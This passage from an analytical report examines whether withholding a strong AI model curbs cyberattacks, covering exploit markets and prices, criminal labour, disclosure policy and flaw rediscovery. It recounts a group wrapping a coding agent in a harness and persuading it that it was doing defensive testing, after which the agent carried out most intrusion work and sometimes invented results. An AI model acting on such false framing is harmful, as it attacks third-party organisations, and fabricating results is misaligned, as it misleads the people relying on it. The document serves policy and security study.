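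Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data from Symantec's security products, collected in July 2013. The data covered more than a million machines for up to three years. They paired attacks on the same machine and checked whether the later one used the same vulnerability as the earlier one, which gave them about 2.3 million records. The later attack became more likely to use a different vulnerability only when the two attacks were about 800 days apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

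Mass attackers also tended to use one exploit for each version of a program, since a second would mostly reach the same machines. The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where they used two. The code for the two was nearly identical, so the second took almost no effort to make. This is only one pair of flaws, but we would expect it if attackers used more exploits whenever exploits became easy to make.

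The data do not rule out a shortage of skill. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only a handful of people can write reliable exploits and everyone else has to wait for them, but they think this unlikely because several sellers compete in underground markets. Their fullest ordinary regression explains only 13% of the variation in how many machines an attack reached. The data are also from a time when software updated itself less often. Allodi and Massacci's earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), found that new exploits arrived at a rate that depended on how often the software was updated, so attackers may have to replace exploits more often now.

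Newer records fit the idea that attackers prefer easy work. Of the flaws VulnCheck added to its records in the first half of 2026, 30% had been public for more than a year and 11% for more than four years, although the typical delay was shorter than in 2025. A third were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons, but that share may be inflated because companies that protect WordPress sites report many of these attacks. According to figures from the security firm Rapid7, reported by Cyber Daily, 62% of newly exploited flaws needed neither a login nor any action by the victim. Knowing how common such flaws are among those attackers ignored would help show whether attackers prefer them.

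XBOW's tests suggest that cheap models can already exploit many flaws in web applications. If mass attackers prefer these flaws, withholding the strongest model protects few of their victims.

### Much criminal work is routine

A criminal business also depends on work that doesn't involve finding or exploiting flaws. Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and Thomas (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who run services that other criminals rent, and studied their posts on forums and in chat channels. The operators spent their time keeping servers running, managing networks of infected machines and dealing with customers. The work was much like ordinary system administration, and so tedious that some burned out and closed their services.

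The chats of Conti, a large ransomware group, show a similar pattern. They were leaked in early 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Conti paid salaries to programmers, testers and administrators, and it had recruiters. *Conti Inc.*, by Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia, used machine learning to sort the messages by topic and found that members discussed business, assigning work and solving customers' problems, as well as malware and technical matters.

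A model that cannot write browser exploits can still help with most of this work. It can maintain servers, test malware against antivirus programs, sort stolen files and answer messages. If this kind of labour limits a group, older models have already raised the number of victims it can handle. A better exploit would help the group only if it had staff or software to deal with the extra victims.

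### What different attackers are short of

Different kinds of attackers are limited by different things. The table gives a rough judgment for each kind, based on the evidence above and some below.

| Attacker | Scarce input | What a stronger model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Mass criminals | Cheap ways to reach and profit from many victims | Little while old exploits still work, more if they have to replace them often |
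| Ransomware groups | Skilled staff time inside victims' networks, and sometimes new exploits | More victims at once, including smaller ones |
| Exploit vendors | The time of expert researchers | More exploits per researcher, including for well-defended software |
| States | Trained operators, and exploits that they can keep secret | More operations at once, and less need to save exploits for the best targets |

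Criminals who run mass attacks seldom write their own exploits. Allodi and colleagues describe them as drawing on a shared pool, often by buying or renting exploits in underground markets. One capable supplier can therefore serve many customers who could never have written the exploit themselves. Even if most criminals lack skill, withholding a model works mainly through its effect on suppliers, who are also best placed to get results from an older model.

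At least some ransomware groups have exploits that nobody has published. VulnCheck reports that more than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware were discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days. By January 2026, about a third still had no public or commercial exploit. The groups must have written these exploits or obtained them privately, so a stronger model would more often save them time or money than give them a new ability. This may not be true of smaller groups that depend on published code.

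Exploit vendors sell to governments and other buyers, and their main cost is expert work. A RAND study cited in *Vulnerability Abundance* found that a working exploit for a zero-day took a median of 22 days to develop, and that zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. If a model cut development time from 22 days to one, each researcher could write about 20 times as many exploits. Exploit prices offer some evidence about whether anyone would buy them all.

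States can buy exploits, train people to write them, or wait for a target to make a mistake, so they can break into most targets if they spend enough. But they have a limited number of operators, and they will not risk a valuable exploit on an unimportant target because using it may reveal it. If the strongest models made exploits cheap, states would accept that risk more readily and could attack more ordinary companies and activists, even if the models gave them no new abilities.

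### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group built a harness around the agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. Few of the intrusions succeeded.

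The group used mostly open-source tools; what was new was how it combined them and how many targets it attacked at once. If its operators still did 10 to 20% of the work, measured in hours, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The actual gain was smaller because the model invented some results, so people had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The group seem to have been skilled attackers who used a commercially available model to save labour, months before Mythos Preview existed.

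A case that Google reported in May 2026 is harder to classify. Criminals had used a model to find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, which they planned to use against many victims. According to a Fortune item quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google thought it might have prevented the operation by discovering the plan, and did not believe that the criminals had used its Gemini model. It is not clear whether they could have found the flaw themselves. If they could, the model saved them effort. If they couldn't, it supplied the skill they lacked, even though it was probably weaker than Mythos Preview, which was then open only to selected organisations.

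Only a controlled experiment can separate skill from effort, and Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues report it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They recruited 157 people of varying skill and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack.

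AI made little measurable difference to how many people finished the chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that the chatbots helped them more with getting started than with the later steps. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more further attempts.

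In June 2026, some of the same researchers published a second test that nearly reversed the result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The instructions contained no useful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the first study had failed at the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

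In 2025, most people lacked the skill to do these tasks, but by the following spring anyone who could install a coding agent could do them for a few dollars. Both tests used models on public sale, not the withheld one, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that public models were enough to make complex attacks widely accessible.

The two studies differ in more than the age of the models, though. People in the first study had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, while an agent types the commands and reads the results. Nobody ran the older models as agents on these challenges, so the improvement could come largely from the harness. In at least one case, an agent also had an easier task because it used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. Nobody was watching the targets for intruders or trying to shut them out, and the attackers did not have to choose victims,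 collect money or avoid arrest.

Criminals may also be slow to adopt what works in a laboratory. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that assessments should consider how attackers actually take up new tools as well as what models can do. Rapid7 found AI use in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true figure could be much higher, because an exploit or email written with AI often looks like any other.

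### What follows if effort is the limit

One conclusion is that withholding a model does little to reduce harm. Public agents already do for $20 what used to require training, and an attacker who would not spend $20 was probably never going to attack. Cutting the price further, to 20 cents, would change almost no decisions. There is also evidence for a stronger version of this argument. Exploits for many targets became much cheaper in the year before mid-2026, but early exploitation hardly increased, so a further fall in cost might have little effect too.

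The same premise could also support the opposite conclusion. If effort is all that holds attackers back, a model that cuts that effort a hundredfold should affect them more than anything else could. Irregular makes this argument when it warns of AI making the hardest parts of an attack easy enough to use broadly instead of selectively.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different exploits in mind. Withholding a model stops only attacks that would justify the cost of finding an exploit with that model but not with earlier ones. For a flaw in a website add-on, the cost with earlier models may already be so low that few attacks meet this condition. For a current browser, the difference in cost may be large, and withholding the model would then prevent real harm, though probably to fewer people than the total number of vulnerabilities suggests.

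Faster patching could also increase the value of cheap exploits. A hypothetical exploit that costs $20,000 and works for 800 days costs its owner $25 a day. If defenders with better tools shorten its life to 40 days, it costs $500 a day, and some attackers will give up. A model that writes replacements for $200 each brings the cost down to $5 a day. An attacker who has enough exploits today may therefore still benefit from a stronger model later, and the slow growth in exploited flaws during early 2026 would be a poor guide to what happens once patching speeds up.

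### Observations that would tell them apart

The best test will come when a model as good as Mythos Preview is widely available without effective safeguards. If attackers were held back by skill, attacks should then come from people who had never managed them before, and should hit current browsers and operating systems as well as easy targets. If they were held back by effort, they should make more attacks of familiar kinds on smaller organisations. They should also replace exploits sooner and begin using several for the same version of a program, as they did with Internet Explorer 7 when the second exploit took little extra work. If attackers already had enough exploits, published flaws and working exploits would keep increasing without a matching rise in victims.

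The timing of any increase in attacks would help to show how much withholding mattered. If the increase began with the public agents of early 2026, those models had probably already removed the obstacle. An increase that came only after general access to stronger models, and mainly in attacks on flaws that older models could not exploit, would suggest that withholding had been preventing attacks.

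We can't tell from the figures for early 2026 whether skill or effort holds attackers back. As CyberScoop noted, Project Glasswing began only in April, and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so none ran for the whole half-year. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. But the people who found these flaws report them to vendors, so we can't infer much from this rate about what attackers would do with the same model.

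If AI reduces the labour an attack takes, one of the most likely effects is that attackers will use the same old exploits against many more victims. Lists of exploited flaws would miss this. Researchers would need counts of intrusions by size of victim, from insurers or firms that investigate break-ins, and data on how long each intruder spent on a victim. If attacks on companies with 50 staff rose with no change in the exploits used, that would mean attackers had been short of labour.

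## What do exploit prices show about what is scarce?

Exploit prices are also evidence of what attackers lack. Sellers have asked as little as $100, and one broker has offered up to $20 million. Part of that range comes from how hard the targets are to attack, and the rest from who is buying and what the seller has to promise.

### Three markets

Software vendors buy reports of flaws through bug bounties. They want to fix the flaws, so they often pay for proof that a flaw exists without requiring a complete attack. Google paid a record $17.1 million this way in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. The security company TrendAI runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' products and passes them to the vendors. TrendAI also holds the Pwn2Own contests, where researchers win cash for breaking into fully patched devices.

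Brokers buy exploits to keep them secret, and resell them mostly to government agencies and contractors (9to5Mac). The best-known brokers are Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, Operation Zero in Russia, and Zerodium, which published the first full price list in November 2015. A researcher who sells to a broker waits for the money. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the terms of one former broker, Maor Shwartz, who took a commission of 15 to 17%. The buyer paid nothing in advance, a share after about two weeks of checking, and the rest over three to six months.

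Sellers on criminal forums offer other criminals exploits, usually for flaws that are already public. They may sell the same exploit to many customers, and some rent exploits out by the week.

### What buyers offer

The table shows the most that each buyer has publicly offered for roughly comparable attacks. The figures come from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer emergency team, and reports by SecurityWeek and Ellis.

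| Buyer | Date of offer | Phone, no action by the user | Browser, full attack | Windows, no action by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2019 for phones, last known list for the rest | Android $2.5 million, iPhone $2 million | Chrome $500,000 | $1 million |
| Operation Zero | 2023 | Up to $20 million | – | – |
| Crowdfense | 2024, still its public list in April 2026 | iPhone $5–7 million, Android $5 million | Chrome $1.5 million, Firefox $300,000 | $1 million |
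| Apple (bounty) | 2025 | Up to $2 million | – | – |
| Google (bounty) | May 2026 | Pixel up to $1.5 million | Chrome $250,000 | – |

The top price for an iPhone attack more than tripled between Zerodium's list and Crowdfense's, while the price for a Windows attack stayed the same. The lists come from different companies, though, so some of the increase may come from Crowdfense having richer customers.

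These figures are all offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence from confirmed sales down to forum adverts, with brokers' public price lists near the bottom. One of its better-supported figures is the $900,000 that the firm Azimuth received for unlocking the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Operation Zero's $20 million offer is much more doubtful. CPO Magazine suggested that the company might never intend to pay that much, or that a state customer might be willing to overpay for first access.

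Ellis compares that offer with the case of Peter Williams, who sold exploits stolen from his employer, a defence contractor, for about $162,000 each, less than 1% of the advertised maximum. The comparison is not quite fair, because stolen goods sell at a discount and the maximum applies only to the best complete attacks on phones. Advertised prices can also be lower than what buyers pay. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, argued that his rivals probably paid more than they advertised and had not updated their lists, according to SecurityWeek.

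### A Russian forum from 2010 to 2017

The best evidence on criminal prices comes from Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017). Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to join an important Russian-language forum, then collected its adverts from July 2010 to April 2017. After excluding sellers whom the forum had banned or members had reported as cheats, he had 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages. All the exploits attacked Microsoft, Adobe or Oracle software.

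Most packages contained a single exploit that the buyer had to adapt, and these cost between $100 and $8,000, with a median of $3,000. Exploit kits, web servers that try several exploits on each visitor, rented for a median of $400, usually for a few weeks. Allodi puts the median price of one exploit at about $2,000. At the time, Google paid $1,000 or less for most flaws in Chrome. Criminals paid somewhat more, but they were buying working exploits.

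Only one of the 19 adverts sampled offered a zero-day, and Allodi found no sign that anyone had bought it. Even so, buyers expected code they could not get for free. When one seller asked $3,000 for a Windows exploit, the administrators stopped the sale because the exploit was about to become public.

New exploits arrived slowly, which is consistent with attackers avoiding building new tools while the old ones work. The typical gap between new exploits for any one vendor's software was about six months. Half appeared more than three months after the flaw became public, though sellers were getting faster by roughly 30% a year.

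Allodi then checked which exploits had appeared in Symantec's records of mass attacks. Of the 78 that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 (85%) had appeared there. Attackers use only about 1% of all published vulnerabilities, so a flaw's presence on the forum was a strong sign that attackers would use it. Cheaper packages were also more likely to appear in attacks. In Allodi's fullest regression, which accounts for the severity of the flaw and the number of replies to the advert, a package at twice the price had about half the odds of mass exploitation.

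This link between price and attacks fits the idea that effort and money limit criminals. But it rests on only 12 exploits that did not appear in Symantec's records, and some of those may have been expensive because buyers used them quietly against a few victims. The records also do not show whether the attacks began before or after the sale. If the relationship were causal and held at lower prices, a tenfold price cut would raise the odds that an exploit is used in attacks about tenfold. But 85% of the traded exploits were already in use, so most of any increase in attacks would have to come from exploits that nobody had yet thought worth building.

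### What sets a price

An exploit sells only if the price is above the seller's minimum and below the buyer's maximum. The seller's minimum covers the labour and computing time, the legal risk, and the chance that nobody buys. The buyer's maximum depends on what the access is worth each month, how long it will last, what it costs to maintain, and whether there is a cheaper way to get it.

Suppose a team spends $1 million building a phone exploit that a spy agency values at $6 million (the figures are invented). If only one team can build it, the price will be close to $6 million, but if ten teams can, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $1 million. Suppose a new model then cuts the cost of building the exploit to $100,000. If there is still only one capable team, the price stays near $6 million and the team keeps the savings. The price falls sharply only if the model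 also lets other teams compete. A stable price therefore does not prove that exploits are still expensive to build.

A high price can also reflect better defences or exclusivity, not just rare skill. In 2019, Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. CERT-EU thought improvements in Android's security were a possible reason, though a surplus of iPhone exploits would have had the same effect. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a forum seller asked $17,000 for sole ownership of what he claimed was an attack on current iPhones, but only $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy. A buyer who shares an exploit risks another customer using it carelessly and alerting the vendor.

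Maintaining an attack can cost more than developing it. Ellis, drawing on talks by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, points out that each update to a phone's software may break an attack, so somebody has to keep repairing it. In Ellis's example, an attack costs $7 million to buy and $200,000 a month to maintain, which comes to $4.8 million in maintenance over two years.

An exploit's price is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 for an exploit against the firewalls and routers that connect an organisation to the internet, a fiftieth of its offer for an Android exploit. But TrendAI notes that attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of organisations. At 300 victims, a $100,000 exploit costs about $333 per victim. TrendAI considers these exploits underpriced, and argues that this makes them attractive to states that want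 exploits they can afford to lose. A simpler explanation for the low price is that these devices have weaker defences, so more people can supply the exploits.

Some buyers pay for the result and leave the method to the seller. Ellis, citing leaked files and a US indictment, reports that the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. A $5 million phone attack used on 100 people would cost $50,000 per victim, which is within that range, but every use risks exposing the attack. If the same attack cost $50,000 in total, its owner could risk using it on someone of minor interest. High prices at the top of the market may therefore benefit ordinary targets most.

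### Why a cheap laboratory exploit is not worth millions

In the ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview's exploits for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, cost about $700 each. Crowdfense, an exploit broker, offers $1.5 million for an attack on Chrome, roughly 2,000 times as much. The two exploits are very different goods, so this gap doesn't show that AI has already made the broker's price absurd.

The test used patched flaws, but brokers want zero-days. It also did not cover escaping Chrome's outer sandbox, which a full attack has to do. A full attack usually needs another exploit as well, to take control of the operating system, and Crowdfense offers $100,000 for one that works on Windows.

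Reliability matters more to a buyer than to a researcher. If an attack has three steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack works only 73% of the time. A failure on a target's phone may crash the browser and give investigators a copy of the exploit. The buyer therefore wants an attack that works on several versions of the software and many kinds of device, leaves few traces, and includes ongoing repairs.

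The buyer also has to trust the seller. Dowd recalled that his former company rarely looked for customers and took on new ones only through introductions from existing customers it trusted. A model can't give a seller a reputation, which may be one reason an unknown person with a good exploit would get much less for it than an established firm would.

A closer comparison became possible in October 2026, when *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that researchers at XBOW had used an OpenAI model to build a full attack on Chrome in six days. Google paid its top price of $250,000 for the attack. The computing cost is not public, but if the project had cost $50,000 in computing and salaries, the bounty would have been five times the cost. The researchers were experts, so the case is better evidence of how much a model can speed up skilled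 work than of what a beginner could do.

### A test

Exploit prices may show whether models are supplying what attackers lack. If easy exploits were scarce because they took labour to produce, their prices should fall first, because the public models of early 2026 let many more people supply them. Prices of exploits for hardened targets should hold until many sellers have a model that can attack those targets. If both sets of prices fell at the same time, the strongest models, or exploits made with them, would probably have spread further than the models' developers intended. If no prices changed, exploits may not have been what attackers lacked.

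Quantities matter as well as prices, because prices can fall either when supply grows or when demand weakens, for example if faster patching makes each exploit useful for less time. Buyers get more exploits in the first case and fewer in the second.

A price gap between easy and hard targets can also open up without AI. On the forum Allodi studied, the rent for exploit kits fell by about a quarter each year, while packages that combined exploits with malware became more expensive. The data included only six kits, but they were the easiest product to use, so this matches the pattern the test predicts for AI. A price change is therefore evidence about models only if its timing fits as well as its direction.

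### Prices since April 2026

The first change fits the prediction well. In early May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Google cut its basic reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500. Researchers noted that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level. Google kept the $250,000 reward for a full attack on Chrome and raised its top reward for an attack on a Pixel phone from $1 million to $1.5 million. It said it was prioritizing flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. It also expected to pay more in total than in 2025, which suggests growing supply more than falling demand.

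Finding flaws was becoming cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests on a critical flaw in V8 that was not in the models' training data. An earlier model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July a newer model found it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI security testing, and its tests cover only the finding of a single flaw. But Chrome's release notes also suggest that finding flaws was getting cheaper. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 353 security fixes in the 20 October version, and credits Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with help on two of the critical ones.

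On 13 October, Google partly reversed the May cut, raising the basic reward to $2,000 and introducing rewards of up to $20,000 for flaws with serious effects (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, noted that the change favours complex memory flaws. The May cut may have driven away researchers whose work Google still needed. In any case, a company that sets its own prices can set them too low, so one cut is weak evidence of what the market would pay.

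Google also had other reasons to pay less for simple reports. Its own AI tools were finding many flaws in Chrome, so an outsider was more likely to report a flaw Google already knew about. Reports also took more time to review. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Apple had limited the number of open reports in August for a similar reason (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Google now wants short reports that contain a working demonstration of the flaw. For these buyers, the scarce input is the time of people who can tell real flaws from false ones, so a report that leaves that work to the vendor is worth very little.

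There is less evidence on hardened targets. Google's top reward for Chrome stayed the same from May to October, although XBOW needed only six days to earn it. If other teams can do the same, Google will either pay that sum many times or lower it. Crowdfense's public prices date from 2024, before any of these models existed, so we can't tell from them whether brokers now pay less.

Low asking prices in some forum adverts may not mean that exploit prices have collapsed. The $17,000 asked for the iPhone attack is about a three-hundredth of Crowdfense's lowest offer for one. But anyone who had such an attack could try to sell it to a broker for millions, so the advert is more likely to be fraudulent or exaggerated. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a one‑click iOS exploit* (2026) describes a second advert that month, which asked $50,000. That exploit worked only on older versions of the iPhone's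 software and required the victim to open a web page, so a lower price is more plausible.

People in the trade expect prices to become less stable. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, uses "half-day" for a zero-day exploit in software that frontier models are searching heavily. The buyer has to assume that someone else will find the flaw soon, so the exploit is worth less from the start. D'Antoine, whose firm Margin Research works in offensive security, thinks the market could swing quickly between a surplus and a shortage of exploits. The price of an iPhone attack could then fall even if no more people could build one. To learn whether models had made such attacks easier to produce, researchers would have to count the working attacks that buyers obtain.

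## What happened when flaws, rather than models, were held back?

Long before anyone withheld an AI model, researchers, software companies and governments argued about whether to keep individual flaws secret. Some said that publishing a flaw arms attackers, and others replied that attackers already know about it or soon will. In April 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to restrict a model, Slashdot's *OpenAI To Limit New Model Release On Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reported that an expert had told Axios the industry had been having this debate for decades. The older debate also produced data on what happened after people kept flaws secret and after they revealed them.

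### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, someone who found a flaw might tell the vendor, and the vendor decided whether to fix it. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in November 1988, the US government funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC. The centre passed reports to vendors and generally waited for a patch before warning the public. Vendors could therefore take as long as they liked, while administrators did not know about flaws that intruders might already be using.

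Some administrators and researchers lost patience and began posting flaws to a mailing list called Bugtraq in 1993, sometimes with a working exploit and before any patch existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that intruders already traded flaws among themselves, and that users who knew of a flaw could at least switch off the affected program. They also expected embarrassment to make vendors write safer software. Critics answered that most attackers would never have found the flaws without help. In 2001, after a series of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called full disclosure "information anarchy" and accused researchers of supplying the blueprints for the worms.

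Coordinated disclosure was a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a patch or a deadline. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in any company's products, has given vendors 90 days.

Project Zero has changed its rules several times. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days before disclosing a flaw, even if the patch came early, so that vendors could do thorough work and users could install it. Since 2021 it has normally withheld technical details for 30 days after the patch if the vendor meets the deadline. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, but gives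 no details that would help an attacker. Companies that build on that product then know a fix is coming. By then, people were arguing less about whether to reveal a flaw than about when to reveal it, to whom, and in how much detail.

### What disclosure did to patches and attacks

For a long time, both sides argued with little evidence. Eric Rescorla complained in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that there were no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus and found that publicity at least makes vendors patch faster. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster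 to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies. People chose which flaws to disclose early, so those choices may explain part of the difference.

Arora, Telang and Xu explained in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) why vendors need this pressure. A vendor bears only part of the loss when attackers hit its customers, so it patches later than would be best for everyone. A deadline makes it patch sooner. In their model, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is generally the best policy.

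Disclosure also affects attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records of attacks on decoy machines. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, because the patch revealed the flaw to attackers. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

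Later data showed that the volume of attacks on a flaw can rise by up to 100,000 times after the flaw is disclosed. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș searched Symantec's records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had been present before the flaws they exploited became public. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used as zero-days, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used that way. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and most hit few machines.

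Secrecy kept these 18 exploits in few hands, but it also left their victims unprotected for most of a year. The study could not include secret flaws that never came to light. Counting attacks also gives little weight to the early ones, which may have targeted valuable victims, and a lot of weight to later attempts that failed because the victim had patched.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham used intrusion alerts from corporate networks to compare attacks on flaws that finders had published in full with attacks on flaws that finders had first revealed to a limited group. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy. But the total volume of attacks was about the same under both methods.

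If withholding a model works the same way, it will delay attacks without making them less frequent. The delay still prevents harm to people who patch their systems in the meantime.

These results also show a weakness in the plan to give defenders a stronger model first. Patches reveal where flaws were, so releasing a large batch of patches from a withheld model would pass some of its discoveries to people using older models, at a time when defenders have many patches to install.

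### How often two people find the same flaw

The claim that others will find the same exploits anyway has a direct counterpart in research on rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that somebody else already knows about. The standard example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for about three years until a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014.

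Intelligence agencies need to know how often others rediscover the flaws they keep secret. A secret flaw does ordinary users little harm if nobody else finds it, but if a foreign service or a criminal does, the agency has left its own citizens exposed. The US government decides whether to disclose flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that officials acting in good faith would seldom disclose a flaw if rediscovery were rare enough and flaws lasted long enough.

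Two studies gave different answers. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for RAND, examined 207 exploits from a private group whose members sold exploits to governments and other buyers. They checked how many of the underlying flaws later became public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 flaws reported in four open-source projects and counted those that a second party had separately reported.

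| Flaws | Number | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| RAND's private exploits, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.76% in a typical year, 40% over all 14 years |

The studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that someone had already reported, many of which were probably easy to find. RAND studied flaws that specialists had chosen because they could build exploits for them. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such specialists look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different methods, such as reading code by hand instead of fuzzing. They also counted a match only when a privately held flaw became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties.

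Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Spies and criminals don't report the flaws they find, so neither study could count them unless the flaws later became public. Few people report a flaw after its patch is released, so Herr and colleagues could detect few rediscoveries after that. This may partly explain why more than 60% of the duplicates they recorded for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Records are also incomplete. Even Heartbleed, the textbook case of rediscovery, is missing from the data because OpenSSL credits only one of its two discoverers.

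There were errors in the other direction too. In the first version of their paper, in July 2017, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. By October they had removed that estimate, because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws it holds. They had also found that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeated reports from Google's own testing software.

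The gap between the studies is smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart's average life of 6.9 years for an exploit assumes a roughly constant risk that its flaw becomes public. The chance that the flaw becomes public within t years is then

1 − e^(−t/6.9)

That gives 13.5% for one year, close to the overall rate of 12.7% in the other study. The 5.76% figure is a median across one-year periods, which varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than the median.

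At this rate, a flaw that a defender found at the start of a six-month lead would have had about a 7% chance of becoming public through someone else before the lead ended. So when people did most of the searching, others usually didn't find a particular flaw soon after the first finder. They did soon find some of the flaws in any large collection, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the type of flaw or the operating system predicted that a flaw would become public quickly, and found no statistically significant predictors.

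### A secret that leaked

A secret flaw can be leaked as well as rediscovered. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the National Security Agency's exploit for the Windows flaw behind WannaCry. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, and WannaCry followed a month later. In June, NotPetya used EternalBlue too. That attack began in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world, and caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion.

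Low rediscovery rates would not have protected anyone from this, because EternalBlue leaked from the people using it rather than being found independently. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the leaked collection, only one had already been found by someone else. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, though they warn against relying on such a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

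An agency that uses a secret exploit also risks revealing it to the victim. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had been using a version of one of the agency's tools since at least March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tool after seeing it used in an attack.

The NSA got intelligence from EternalBlue for several years. The value of that intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether keeping the flaw from Microsoft was a mistake. But if the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer machines would have been unpatched in 2017.

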